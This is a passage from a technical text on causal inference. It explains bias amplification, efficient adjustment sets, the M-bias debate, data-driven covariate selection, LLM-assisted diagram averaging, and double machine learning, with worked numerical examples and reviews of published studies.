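Adjusting for a variable that directly affects only X can make existing bias worse. Suppose patients who live near a clinic (Z) get more physiotherapy (X), which helps them recover (Y). Unmeasured motivation (U) leads to both more physiotherapy and better recovery. The coefficients are 0.8 for Z → X, 0.4 for U → X, 0.5 for U → Y and 0.3 for X → Y, which is the true effect.

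The correlations follow from Wright's rule:

- X and Y: 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50
- X and Z: 0.8
- Y and Z: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

Without adjustment, the estimated effect is 0.50, which is 0.20 too high. Adjusting for nearness gives (0.50 − 0.8 × 0.24) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.308 / 0.36 ≈ 0.86, which is 0.56 too high.

Adjusting for nearness (Z) amplifies the bias because it removes variation in X that is unrelated to motivation and therefore harmless. Nearness accounts for 0.64 of the variance of X, so only 0.36 is left among patients who live equally far away. Motivation contributes 0.16 in either case, so its share rises from 16% to 44%. In general, adjusting for Z divides the bias by 1 − b², where b is the coefficient of Z → X. If there is no hidden confounding, there is no bias to amplify.

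Using propensity scores may encourage an analyst to choose variables by how well they predict the treatment, which would mean picking nearness first. In this example, nearness is useful as an instrument rather than as an adjustment variable. Dividing its correlation with Y by its correlation with X gives 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.30, the true effect. This method relies on the model being linear and on nearness affecting recovery only through physiotherapy.

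### Choosing the most precise set

With unlimited data, all valid sets give the same answer. With a finite sample, some give much noisier estimates than others. Henckel, Perković and Maathuis (2020), in *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment*, show that in a linear model with n cases and a valid set Z, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(variance of Y left unexplained by X and Z) / (n × variance of X left unexplained by Z)

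A good adjustment set should explain as much of Y as possible and as little of X as possible. Adjusting for a cause of Y reduces the unexplained variation in Y, which makes the estimate more precise. Adjusting for an unnecessary cause of X leaves less variation in X from which to estimate the effect, so the estimate becomes noisier.

The choice between valid adjustment sets can greatly affect precision. In one small diagram, B affects both X and Y, A affects only X, and C affects Y but not X. Henckel and colleagues drew the diagram's coefficients at random. In the first draw, the variance of the estimated effect of X on Y (multiplied by n) was 5.38 after adjusting for A and B, the parents of X, and 0.94 after adjusting for B and C. An analyst who adjusted for the parents of X would need almost six times as much data to match the precision of adjusting for B and C.

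Henckel and colleagues proved that one valid set always has the lowest large-sample variance in a linear model, whatever the coefficients. To find it:

1. List the variables on the directed paths from X to Y, including Y but not X.
2. List all the parents of those variables.
3. Remove X and the forbidden variables.

In Pearl's six-covariate diagram, the variables on the directed path from X to Y are the mediator X₆ and Y itself. Their parents are X, X₄, X₅ and X₆, and excluding the treatment X and the mediator X₆ leaves the optimal set {X₄, X₅}. In the blood-pressure pill example, this means adjusting for blood pressure and the state of the arteries rather than for blood pressure and the health plan. Both sets remove the confounding, but the state of the arteries helps explain strokes, while the health plan only helps explain who takes the pill.

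Why not just take the parents of Y and drop the forbidden ones? Witte, Henckel and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficient Adjustment in Causal Graphs*, give an example where this fails. Their diagram connects 12 early symptoms of schizophrenia, and the question is how alienation affects delusional thinking. One parent of delusional thinking is living in a fantasy world, which is a mediator. Dropping it leaves only cognitive derailment, and this back-door path stays open:

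alienation ← social anxiety → active isolation → suspiciousness → living in a fantasy world → delusional thinking

Suspiciousness is also a mediator, so its parents count too, which adds active isolation to the set and blocks the path. Witte and colleagues prove that the simple rule does work after one redraws the diagram without the forbidden variables other than X and Y, keeping the influences that passed through them.

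To test the optimal set in finite samples, Henckel and colleagues generated 10,000 random diagrams with 10 to 100 variables and simulated 100 datasets from each, with 125 to 10,000 cases. On average, the mean squared error with the optimal set was less than half the error with the parents of X or with no adjustment. Only the set of all ancestors of X and Y that aren't forbidden came close. This set always contains the optimal one, so it requires measuring more variables.

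The gains were smaller when an algorithm had to estimate the diagram from the data. In the simulations with a single treatment, the optimal set's error was more than 1.5 times the alternative's in 1% to 7% of cases with an estimated diagram, depending on the alternative, and in at most 0.2% of cases with the true diagram.

Henckel and colleagues also used measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human immune cells, taken under eight experimental conditions. For each of three proposed diagrams, adjusting for the optimal set gave a lower estimated variance on average than adjusting for the parents of X. The improvement was modest, which they attribute to the diagrams being small and sparse, so that the two sets often overlap. Because the true effects in these cells are unknown, the comparison can't establish whether the less noisy estimates were also closer to the truth.

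The result doesn't depend on linearity. Rotnitzky and Smucler (2019), in *Efficient adjustment sets for population average treatment effect estimation*, proved that the same set is optimal for a broad class of estimators that assume no particular form for the functions, including inverse probability weighting with a flexibly estimated propensity score. Their formulas also show that adjusting for unnecessary causes of X increases the variance of the estimate, because the weights 1/P(x|z) vary more and a few people then have a large influence. For a series of treatments over time, however, they found diagrams in which no single set is best for every distribution.

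When the optimal set includes a variable that nobody measured, the best measured set can depend on the strengths of the arrows. Henckel and colleagues give the example of an M-graph with an added effect of X on Y. If U₂ is hidden but U₁ is measured, the empty set and {U₁, Z} are both valid. With one choice of coefficients, the variance is 0.97 for the empty set and 0.75 for {U₁, Z}. With another, it is 0.50 for the empty set and 0.56 for {U₁, Z}. Z is a bad control by itself, but adjusting for it alongside U₁ can improve precision because Z carries information about U₂, a cause of Y.

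### The dispute over pre-treatment covariates

An analyst could measure both the instrument and the middle variable of the M-graph before treatment, so they are counterexamples to the common advice to adjust for every pre-treatment covariate. Donald Rubin defended this advice in letters to *Statistics in Medicine* in 2008 and 2009, after the epidemiologist Ian Shrier raised the M-graph as an objection.

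Rubin's main argument is that an observational study should resemble a randomised trial as closely as possible. Randomisation tends to balance all pre-treatment covariates between the treated and untreated groups. A researcher who knowingly leaves one of these covariates unbalanced gives up part of what makes a trial convincing. Rubin also argued, as a Bayesian, that ignoring an observed covariate is unscientific.

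Pearl replied that balancing an observed covariate can unbalance hidden ones. In one of his examples, the treatment is smoking, the outcome is lung disease and the observed covariate is seat-belt use. People's attitude to social norms affects smoking and seat-belt use, while their attitude to health affects seat-belt use and lung disease. This is an M-graph with seat-belt use in the middle, so adjusting for seat-belt use creates a spurious association between smoking and lung disease.

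The analogy with a trial doesn't justify the advice, because in a trial no arrows point into X, so there are no back-door paths that a pre-treatment covariate could open. Henckel and colleagues prove that adjusting for such covariates in a trial can only improve the large-sample precision of a linear estimate. This guarantee doesn't hold when people choose their own treatment. Pearl's answer to the Bayesian argument was that the diagram is information too. A Bayesian who is sure of the M-graph can take Z into account and still conclude that the unadjusted estimate is correct.

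Pearl is right in principle, but Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, found that in linear models M-bias tends to be small compared with confounding bias. They also found that mild departures from the M-graph, in which the two hidden causes are correlated or Z is itself a confounder, tended to increase confounding bias faster than M-bias. They concluded that adjusting for a given covariate is generally the better choice.

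The likely reason is that M-bias is roughly the product of four coefficients, one for each arrow of the M. If Z also affects Y directly, leaving Z out creates a confounding bias that is the product of only three. If all four arrows of the M have a coefficient of 0.3, adjusting for Z leaves less bias than not adjusting when the direct effect of Z on Y exceeds about 0.09. With coefficients of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.27.

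A correlation between the hidden causes can also make adjusting for Z the better choice. With coefficients of 0.3, a positive correlation of just over 0.05 is enough. If the correlation is negative, the confounding bias and the M-bias have the same sign, and adjusting for Z increases the total bias.

Strong colliders are also realistic. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of a study of whether one person's civic engagement leads to a friend's. Altruism might affect both how engaged people are and whom they befriend. Friendship is then the collider in an M-graph, and a study that includes only pairs of friends conditions on it by design. A general finding that M-bias tends to be small gives little reassurance about such a study.

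Ding and Miratrix's argument also applies only weakly to instruments. In the physiotherapy example, adjusting for nearness to the clinic raised the bias from 0.20 to 0.56. Adjusting would be the better choice only if nearness had a direct effect on recovery of more than 0.44, which is larger than the effect of the physiotherapy. If nearness affected physiotherapy with a coefficient of only 0.3, adjusting would raise the bias from 0.20 to 0.22, and a direct effect above 0.07 would be enough to justify it. The pre-treatment covariates most worth leaving out are therefore those that strongly predict the treatment and have no plausible influence on the outcome except through the treatment.

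## Choosing adjustment variables without a complete diagram

All the rules so far require a diagram, and analysts often know too little to draw one. In general, they can't choose adjustment variables from the data alone, because diagrams that fit the data equally well can imply different effects. For the same reason, they can't rely on keeping the covariates that improve a regression's fit.

In the school example, the same data are compatible with an effect of 0.20 or 0.50, depending on whether the test of knowledge came before or after the course. They are also compatible with an effect of 0, because a diagram that places the exam result before the course can reproduce the same joint distribution if it has an arrow between every pair of variables. We can rule out that diagram because we know the exam came after the course, but we couldn't rule it out from the correlations alone.

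With more variables, some pairs are usually independent, which rules out some diagrams but rarely all except one. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling*, give an example in which an algorithm narrows data generated from a known diagram to three possible diagrams. An analyst could estimate the effect under each possible diagram, but the number of diagrams can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, avoid listing the diagrams by working on the whole class at once, allowing for hidden common causes and selection. Their algorithm returns either a formula for the effect valid in every diagram of the class or a failure. It would have to return a failure for the school's three variables.

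Analysts without a complete diagram can ask an expert for part of it, look for special cases in which the data are enough to choose the adjustment variables, or average over several candidate diagrams.

### Adjusting for every known cause

In 2011, VanderWeele and Shpitser proposed the disjunctive cause criterion, which requires the analyst to know only whether each measured pre-treatment covariate is a direct or indirect cause of X or Y. The analyst adjusts for every covariate that causes X, Y or both. If the measured pre-treatment covariates include any sufficient adjustment set, the set chosen this way is sufficient too.

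The reason is the same as in their proof about minimal sufficient sets. Every member of such a set is an ancestor of X or Y, and adding other ancestors that X doesn't affect keeps the set sufficient. The criterion therefore avoids M-bias by excluding the middle variable of the M-graph when it causes neither X nor Y, whereas Rubin's advice to adjust for every pre-treatment covariate would include it.

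The guarantee holds only if the measured covariates include a sufficient set. Guo and Zhao point out that checking this can be as hard as choosing the confounders. In the physiotherapy example, nearness to the clinic causes X, and nobody measured motivation. An analyst who follows the criterion adjusts for nearness, which amplifies the bias even though every judgement the analyst made about nearness was correct. The criterion also starts from a fixed list of measured variables, so it is of little help in deciding what to measure when planning a study.

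### Building the graph by asking questions

Guo and Zhao designed their method, iterative graph expansion, for planning a study. It starts with only X and Y, joined by a dashed line that represents possible confounding. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a dashed line and ask the user for measured variables that block every confounding arc between its two ends, that is, every route by which a common cause reaches both.
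2. If such variables exist, erase the line, add them to the graph, and draw dashed lines from each new variable to all the others.
3. If the two ends have no common cause left to block, just erase the line.
4. If they have one that no measured variables can block, make the line solid.

The method stops when no chain of lines connects X to Y. The variables it has added then form a sufficient adjustment set. When there are several possible answers, the method tries each in turn.

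Guo and Zhao demonstrate it on the butterfly diagram, in which B causes X and Y, C causes X and B, and D causes B and Y. In a simplified version of the blood-pressure pill example, X is the pill and Y is a stroke. B is blood pressure before treatment, C is a stressful job whose health plan pays for the pill, and D is a gene that raises blood pressure and also leads to strokes in other ways.

| Line examined | User's answer | Lines that remain |
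|---|---|---|
| X – Y | B blocks all the arcs | B – X, B – Y |
| B – Y | D blocks all the arcs | B – X, D – X, D – Y, D – B |
| D – Y | No common cause | B – X, D – X, D – B |

No line now reaches Y, so the method returns {B, D}. The user never had to mention the stressful job. Choosing the line B – X in the second step would have returned {B, C} instead. Guo and Zhao recommend choosing lines close to Y for precision, and {B, D} is the optimal set here. If nobody had measured the gene, the line B – Y would become solid, and the method would return {B, C}. If nobody had measured the job either, it would report that no measured set is sufficient.

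The user has to judge whether two variables have a common cause whose influence on both is not yet fully accounted for, whether someone can measure that cause, and, if not, which measured variables transmit all of its influence on one of the two. These judgments don't require an understanding of colliders or d-separation.

Guo and Zhao prove that the method is sound, meaning that if every set the user supplies blocks all the arcs in question, every set the method returns is sufficient. It is also complete, meaning that if the user supplies all the minimal blocking sets at every step, the method finds all the minimal sufficient adjustment sets. On a published diagram about whether warming up prevents sports injuries, the method finds the first set after examining three lines and eventually finds all seven.

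Both results assume that the user answers correctly. Suppose the user has never heard of the gene and answers that blood pressure and strokes have no common cause. The method then erases the line B – Y and returns {B}, which leaves a path open through the job and the gene. The method doesn't use data, so it can't detect the mistake. In Guo and Zhao's examples, the answers come from a known diagram, so the examples don't show how often a real expert would answer correctly.

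### Searching the data around the treatment

In some cases the data can identify a sufficient set without an expert. Doris Entner, Patrik Hoyer and Peter Spirtes gave a rule for this in 2013. Let Z be a set of covariates and W another covariate, none of which X or Y affects. If

- W and Y are dependent given Z, and
- W and Y are independent given Z and X,

then X affects Y, and Z is a sufficient adjustment set. The first condition means that some path from W to Y is open. The second means that X blocks every such path, so the association must pass through X. If a back-door path from X to Y were still open, X would be a collider between W and that path, and conditioning on X would make W and Y dependent.

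Nearness to the clinic can serve as W in the physiotherapy example. Its correlation with recovery is 0.24, but among patients with the same amount of physiotherapy the correlation is about −0.31. The second condition fails, so the rule correctly doesn't accept the empty set. If the analyst had also measured motivation, nearness and recovery would be independent given physiotherapy and motivation, and the rule would return motivation as the adjustment set. So a variable can help identify the right set even when adjusting for it would be harmful.

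A companion rule detects the absence of an effect. It applies if, given some Z, either X and Y are independent or W is associated with X but not with Y. When neither rule applies, the independences in the data don't determine whether X affects Y.

Entner and colleagues' method searches all subsets of the covariates, and 20 covariates have more than a million subsets. In 2025, Zheng Li and colleagues showed that the search can be limited to the Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set of measured variables that makes Y independent of all the other measured variables. Both methods allow hidden common causes but assume that neither X nor Y affects any covariate.

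Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation*, drop that assumption. Without it, the Markov blanket of Y may contain only variables that X affects on the way to Y, and no subset of those is a valid adjustment set. They prove that if any valid set exists among the measured variables, one exists within the Markov blanket of X. Their algorithm first learns the arrows around X, as far as the data determine them, to exclude possible effects of X. It then applies versions of the two rules. A third rule covers some cases in which no suitable W exists, by adjusting for the measured parents of X and certain neighbours that may cause X or share a hidden cause with it.

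They tested the algorithm on data about a job-training programme, for which a randomised experiment had put the average effect on trainees' earnings at $886.

| Search method | Estimated effect | Error | Independence tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All covariates | $931 | 5% | 1,732 |
| Markov blanket of Y | $989 | 12% | 176 |
| Markov blanket of X | $855 | 4% | 303 |

In 2024, Jacqueline Maasch and colleagues published another method that allows covariates affected by X. It gave an estimate of −$13,598. The differences in the table are too small to rank the three methods, since the experimental figure is also an estimate. This dataset also doesn't test the new method's main advantage, because the covariates are personal characteristics and earlier earnings, which the training can't have affected.

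Liu and colleagues' test on data from 4,642 births in Pennsylvania is more direct, because they added a variable that the mother's smoking affects. Their method's estimate came closest to the 200 to 250 gram reduction in birth weight that earlier studies had found from smoking. But those studies also relied on adjustment, so a hidden common cause could have biased them in the same way. Simulations provide the best evidence, because the true effect is known. In simulations on four benchmark networks of 20 to 76 variables, some of which were hidden, the method had the lowest or nearly the lowest error.

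The guarantees assume faithfulness and error-free independence tests. If confounding happens to cancel a drug's benefit, for example, the algorithm will report no effect. The search can also be slow when X has a large Markov blanket, because in the worst case each additional variable doubles the number of subsets.

### Feedback among the covariates

All these methods assume that the diagram has no loops. But a person's income can affect their lifestyle, which affects their health, which affects their income. In *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation*, Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar (2026) proved that the search around Y still works when the covariates form such loops, even with hidden common causes.

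Their proof replaces each loop with a loop-free set of arrows that implies the same independences. Since the rules use only independences, they give the same answers for both diagrams. The proof requires a more general version of d-separation and assumes that the equations have a unique solution despite the loops.

In simulations, the share of cases where neither rule applied was generally below 20% with loops and usually about 25% without them. The estimates were also more accurate with loops, and Garcez Vicente and colleagues can't explain why.

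The treatment X must not be part of a loop, because if X and a covariate affect each other, the rule can return that covariate as an adjustment set even though it is an effect of X. Garcez Vicente and colleagues also keep the assumption that X and Y affect no covariates, while Liu and colleagues drop it but rule out loops. It is an open problem whether a local search can keep its guarantees without either assumption.

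### Averaging over candidate diagrams

Instead of settling on one adjustment set, an analyst can keep several and weight them by plausibility. *CAUSALGUARD* (2026) describes a method that does this with the help of a language model:

1. For every ordered pair of variables, ask the language model whether the first directly causes the second, and turn the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a probability for the arrow.
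2. Draw many candidate diagrams at random using these probabilities, while respecting what is known about the order of events.
3. Remove arrows that conditional-independence tests on the data don't support.
4. Find a smallest back-door set for each diagram, and weight the set by how well its diagrams fit the data and how plausible the language model found them.
5. For each set, compute a noisy stand-in for every person's treatment effect, and average these stand-ins using the weights.
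6. Use held-out data to set the width of an interval so that it contains the averaged stand-in for a new person at least 90% of the time.

When two diagrams fit the data equally well, their relative weights depend only on the language model. This happens with the diagram that places the school's test of knowledge before the course and the one that places it after. If the language model assigned them equal plausibility, the averaged estimate would be 0.35, which is wrong under both.

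The method avoids this case by treating all covariates as earlier than the treatment unless the analyst marks them as later. It also assumes no hidden common causes. But under these two assumptions, adjusting for all the earlier covariates already removes the confounding, because they include every parent of X. Averaging over smaller sets can make the estimate more precise but isn't needed for validity, and a set that wrongly omits a confounder adds bias.

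The paper compares the method on five benchmarks with two others that compute intervals in a similar way but use no diagrams.

| Benchmark | Interval should contain | Coverage | Width | Narrower of the two alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | True effect | 99.9% | 10.87 | 17.79 |
| Twins | True effect | 97.1% | 0.181 | 0.15 |
| Jobs | Averaged stand-in | 93.5% | 36,936 | 74,875 |
| Sachs | Averaged stand-in | 92.9% | 4.26 | 2.42 |
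| ACIC2019 | Averaged stand-in | 93.3% | 4.37 | 3.86 |

Average coverage exceeded the 90% target on all five benchmarks, but the intervals were narrower than those of both alternatives on only two. On one of those two, the job-training data, an interval almost $37,000 wide is of little use when the average effect is around $900.

In another test, the researchers added a collider, a variable that both the treatment and the outcome affect, to the IHDP data. Forcing a simple method to adjust for it reduced coverage to 82% and produced about three times the error of *CAUSALGUARD*. This confirms that adjusting for a collider does harm, but it provides little evidence about whether the new method can recognise one, because the researchers had marked the variable as occurring after the treatment and the method automatically excludes such variables.

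The language model made little difference on real data. With samples of 50 or 200 from two of the benchmarks, replacing its probabilities with uniform or even inverted ones changed the interval width by at most 7%. On synthetic data designed to be ambiguous, the width varied by 28% to 38%. *CAUSALGUARD* therefore treats the language model's output as proposals, which the data can outweigh when the diagrams differ in fit. So the results aren't evidence that language models can draw correct causal diagrams.

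Getting a whole diagram right is also much harder than judging a single arrow. Twenty variables form 190 pairs. Even if the order of the variables were known and each pair had an independent 95% chance of being right, a randomly drawn diagram would be entirely correct only about 6 times in 100,000. The method needs only a valid adjustment set, not the whole diagram, but it cannot confirm that any of its candidate diagrams supplies one.

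The 90% guarantee applies to the averaged stand-in, not the true effect, so it holds even if every candidate diagram is wrong. That average approaches the true effect in large samples only under further conditions, including that the weights concentrate on valid adjustment sets. In the heart-transplant example, nobody recorded who smoked, so no candidate set could include smoking. The method's intervals would still cover the averaged stand-in at the guaranteed rate, but the estimates at their centre would make transplants look safer than they are.

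## Machine learning as an estimator of causal effects

Once an analyst has chosen an adjustment set, estimating the effect becomes a prediction problem. Standardisation requires predictions of the outcome, and inverse weighting requires predictions of the treatment. When the only covariate is a yes-or-no variable, the analyst can read both off a small table. With twenty covariates, most strata contain few people or none, so the analyst has to assume a shape for the relationships, such as a straight line. A machine-learning model can learn the shape from the data instead.

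The causal diagram determines which variables belong in Z, and the learner estimates how X and Y depend on them. In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) write that no estimation method can replace careful reasoning about identifying assumptions. One of their examples is a study of how the pay for a small online job affects the time it takes to fill. The job's type and difficulty influence both, and much of the information about them is in the text of the advertisement. Nobody knows in advance what function of the text to adjust for, so a flexible learner is useful.

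### Why a plain regularised regression leaves bias

Suppose the effect of X on Y is the same for everyone and the other relationships can have any shape:

Y = θX + g(Z) + U and X = m(Z) + V

Here θ is the effect, g and m are unknown functions, and U and V are disturbances that Z does not help predict. One approach is to learn g, subtract its predictions from Y, and regress the remainder on X. Learners that handle many covariates are regularised, which means they penalise complexity to predict new cases better. The lasso, for example, is a linear regression that shrinks all the coefficients towards zero and sets some to exactly zero. Regularisation makes the predictions more stable, but it also leaves part of the confounding in place.

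In the physiotherapy example, suppose the analyst has now measured motivation (Z), which affects physiotherapy with a coefficient of 0.4 and recovery with a coefficient of 0.5. The true effect of physiotherapy is 0.30. If regularisation shrinks the 0.5 to 0.4, the recovery scores still depend on motivation with a coefficient of 0.1 after the analyst subtracts the predictions. Because motivated patients also get more physiotherapy, the regression adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to the effect of physiotherapy and gives an estimate of 0.34.

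The lasso can also drop a confounder entirely. If Z affects X with a coefficient of 0.8 and Y with a coefficient of only 0.1, adding Z to a regression that already contains X explains less than an additional 0.4% of the variance of Y. A method designed only to predict Y may well leave Z out, which biases the estimated effect of X on Y by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

### Double machine learning

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, reduce this bias by predicting the treatment as well as the outcome. A common version of their method works as follows:

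1. Split the data into several parts, called folds, and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, train one model to predict Y from Z and another to predict X from Z.
3. In the fold set aside, subtract the predictions from the actual values. The residuals are the parts of Y and X that Z did not predict.
4. Regress the residuals of Y on the residuals of X. The slope is an estimate of θ.
5. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the estimates.

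If both models are ordinary linear regressions and the analyst does not split the data, the slope equals the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and Z. Double machine learning extends this old result to learners of any kind.

The second prediction helps because the bias now depends on the product of two errors. Confounding remains only to the extent that the residuals of both X and Y still contain traces of Z. In the physiotherapy example, if each model shrinks its coefficient by the same percentage, the estimates are:

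| Shrinkage | Predicting only the outcome | Predicting outcome and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.340 | 0.309 |
| 10% | 0.320 | 0.302 |

Halving the shrinkage halves the bias of the first method but cuts the bias of the second to about a quarter. In large samples, each model's error only needs to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, but the product of two errors that size is 0.01, comparable to ordinary sampling error.

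The folds deal with overfitting. A model that memorised its training data would predict every case exactly, so the residuals would all be zero, whatever the effect of X. Milder overfitting distorts the residuals less but can still bias the slope. Because each model makes predictions only for cases it was not trained on, the noise it has memorised doesn't affect their residuals. Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed a learner that overfits and found substantial bias when they used the same data for both steps. Splitting the data in two and swapping the halves removed the bias.

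A yes-or-no treatment may affect some people more than others. To estimate its average effect, the method combines standardisation with inverse weighting. With ĝ(x,z) for the predicted outcome and m̂(z) for the predicted probability of treatment, the estimate is the average over all cases of

ĝ(1,z) − ĝ(0,z) + x(y − ĝ(1,z))/m̂(z) − (1 − x)(y − ĝ(0,z))/(1 − m̂(z))

The first two terms are standardisation, and the other two use weighted prediction errors to correct it. This estimator is doubly robust, meaning it approaches the true effect if either model is correct. In the heart-transplant example, an outcome model that ignored how ill the patients were would predict a risk of death of 7/13 with a transplant. After weighting, the transplant patients count as 20 people, of whom 10 died, but the model predicts 10.8 deaths. The correction lowers the predicted risk to the right value, 0.5.

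In *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference*, Kwon and Steiner (2026) point out that when the lasso selects covariates separately for the two models, one model can introduce a collider bias or amplify a bias that the other cannot correct. They propose refitting both models with every covariate selected for either one. In their simulations, this consistently removed more confounding bias than keeping the selections separate. But machine learning did not always beat conventional doubly robust estimation, even under conditions that favoured the lasso.

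The choice of learner can also change the estimate substantially, as Ahrens and colleagues found when they compared several reasonable learners in the study of online jobs. Fuhr, Berens and Papies (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, reviewed 36 published applications of the method and found that 27 had tried only one learning algorithm. The lasso was among the most common choices, but their simulations showed that it gives biased estimates when the confounding is nonlinear, unless the analyst adds suitable transformations of the covariates by hand. They recommend gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, as the default.

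### A better learner cannot repair a wrong set

Double machine learning can handle hundreds of covariates, so researchers may be inclined to include every available one and let the algorithm choose. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) tested this approach in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, using a version of the method called double selection. It uses the lasso once to find covariates that predict Y and once to find covariates that predict X, then runs an ordinary regression of Y on X and all the covariates found.

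Hünermund and colleagues simulated datasets with 1,000 cases and 100 covariates each, and set the true direct effect of X on Y to 1. In the main simulations, 10 of the covariates were connected to X and Y and the other 90 were irrelevant. The researchers compared four diagrams, in which the 10 covariates were common causes of X and Y, middle variables of M-graphs, mediators, or mediators that shared a hidden cause with Y. They ran 10,000 simulations and then varied the number of connected covariates.

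| Role of the connected covariates | Bias with 1 | Bias with 10 | Bias with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common causes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Middle of the M-graph | −0.054 | −0.120 | −0.134 |
| Mediators | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Mediators with a hidden cause in common with Y | −0.134 | −0.534 | −0.728 |

Double selection did well when the covariates were common causes, much better than using the lasso only to predict Y. A single bad control among 100 covariates biased the estimate by 5% in the M-graph and 13% in the last case. The figures for mediators refer to the direct effect, which double selection estimated accurately in the third case. An analyst who wanted the total effect would have got the wrong answer from the same regression.

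Double selection's main advantage over a plain lasso is that it also selects variables that predict the treatment, but this provides no protection here. The middle variables of the M-graph had no effect on anything, but they were strongly correlated with X, so the algorithm selected them. Double selection most often picked all 10, while the plain lasso most often picked 5. The two methods had almost the same bias, −0.120 and −0.119. Allowing only pre-treatment covariates would not have helped either, as in Pearl's seat-belt example. In the physiotherapy example, double selection would probably also pick nearness to the clinic, which would amplify the bias if nobody had measured motivation.

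Hünermund and colleagues also estimated the gap between men's and women's wages in six waves of a US survey from 1981 to 2011. The original study used 50 control variables but deliberately left out marital status, because it probably depends on women's decisions about work. When Hünermund and colleagues made marital status available, the algorithm selected it in every wave, and the estimated gap was on average 10.6% larger than in an ordinary regression without it. Since nobody knows the true gap, this shows only that the estimate is sensitive to one variable. The original controls also include occupation, which is probably a mediator, so none of these estimates is the total effect of gender on wages.

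These results count against a common use of double machine learning but not its theory, which already assumes ignorability given Z. Hünermund and colleagues call it circular to justify that assumption by the number of covariates the method can handle. They recommend using the method to learn the shape of the relationships with a small set of covariates, each of which the analyst can defend including.

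Missing confounders cause the same difficulty. Fuhr and colleagues describe a study of advertising on Facebook that compared double machine learning with randomised trials. With neural networks as learners, the method came closer to the trials' results than a simple comparison did, but still failed to reproduce them. The researchers attributed this to Facebook not having recorded all the data it used to decide who saw the advertisements.

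### Confounders in text and images

Sometimes a confounder is recorded only in unstructured data, such as images. For example, doctors choose a treatment for kidney stones partly by the size of the stone, which also affects whether the treatment works, but the size may be recorded only in a scan. Training a network to extract such information usually takes more scans than a medical study has. Analysts can instead run the scans through a network already trained on other images and adjust for its representation of each scan, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers.

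Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, set out when this is valid. They assume that the scan W is a sufficient adjustment set by itself. The representation R must then satisfy

E[E(Y|x,R)] = E[E(Y|x,W)] for x = 0 and x = 1

where the outer averages are over the whole population. In words, standardising by the representation must give the same result as standardising by the scan. The network may discard any other information. For a fracture, it can lose track of which arm is broken as long as it preserves how bad the break is, if only the severity influences both the treatment and the recovery.

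Some learners have trouble even with a valid representation, because its individual numbers have no fixed meaning. The next layer of the network multiplies them by a matrix of weights, so one could rotate the representation, reverse the rotation in the weights, and get a network with exactly the same output. Suppose one version consists of severity (S) and image brightness (B). An equivalent version consists of (S + B)/√2 and (S − B)/√2. A model of the treatment that needs only S in the first version needs both numbers in the second. With a thousand numbers, almost any rotation spreads the severity over all of them.

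The lasso works well under sparsity, when only a few covariates matter, but there is no reason to expect sparsity in a representation whose coordinates are arbitrary. Decision trees have a similar problem because they split on one coordinate at a time. Rotation doesn't affect ordinary linear regression, and it preserves the smoothness of a function and the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Schulte and colleagues estimated this number at around 12 for chest X-rays whose representations had 1,024 coordinates. They proved that neural networks can exploit such structure to learn fast enough for double machine learning, if the functions involved are smooth enough for their number of inputs.

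They tested this on film reviews and on chest X-rays of children, with simulated treatments and outcomes. Children with pneumonia had a 70% chance of treatment, compared with 30% for the others, and pneumonia also worsened the outcome. The true treatment effect was 2. Double machine learning with linear models on the representation gave nearly unbiased estimates, while the versions with the lasso and with random forests, which average many decision trees, remained biased. The results for film reviews were similar, with a positive review in place of pneumonia. When the confounding depended on the representation in a more complicated way, neural networks worked but random forests did not. Without pre-training, networks trained on 500 X-rays, or on all 3,769, left a strong bias.

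These experiments are good evidence about which learners to use, but weaker evidence about whether a representation will satisfy the validity condition in a real study. In the more complicated simulations, Schulte and colleagues computed the confounder from the representation itself, so the representation could not have lost it. A network trained on chest X-rays should also detect pneumonia. But a surgeon may respond to a detail that the network did not need to preserve for its training task, and the adjusted estimate would then be biased without any warning.

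A representation can also contain bad controls. For example, a scan might reveal which hospital took it, and the hospital might affect only the treatment. An analyst can't remove the information about the hospital by deleting a column, because it is spread across all the numbers in the representation.

### Adjusting thousands of clinical associations

One response is to break the representation into parts that people can name. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this for 14,652 Stanford patients with abdominal CT scans. They used sparse autoencoders to split representations of the scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results into 4,285 features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs each representation from a small number of active features. Many of these features correspond to recognisable findings, such as cirrhosis or hardened arteries.

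Holland and colleagues then tested every feature against 141 diseases diagnosed one to four years after the scan. In 4,463 of the 604,185 pairs, the feature was significantly associated with a higher risk of the disease. Many of these associations could be confounded. For instance, fluid in the abdomen predicts liver cancer, but cirrhosis can cause both.

For each of the 4,463 associations, they estimated an adjusted odds ratio by double machine learning, with gradient boosting as the learner. Nobody drew a diagram. The adjustment set came from a fixed procedure:

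- Include age, sex, body mass index, alcohol use, smoking and race.
- Add up to ten other features, taking those with the highest unadjusted odds ratios for the disease.
- Skip any feature whose correlation with the tested feature is 0.35 or more in size, since it might be a mediator or another measure of the same thing.
- Don't adjust a feature of the scans for features of the radiologists' reports, or the reverse, because both describe the same images.

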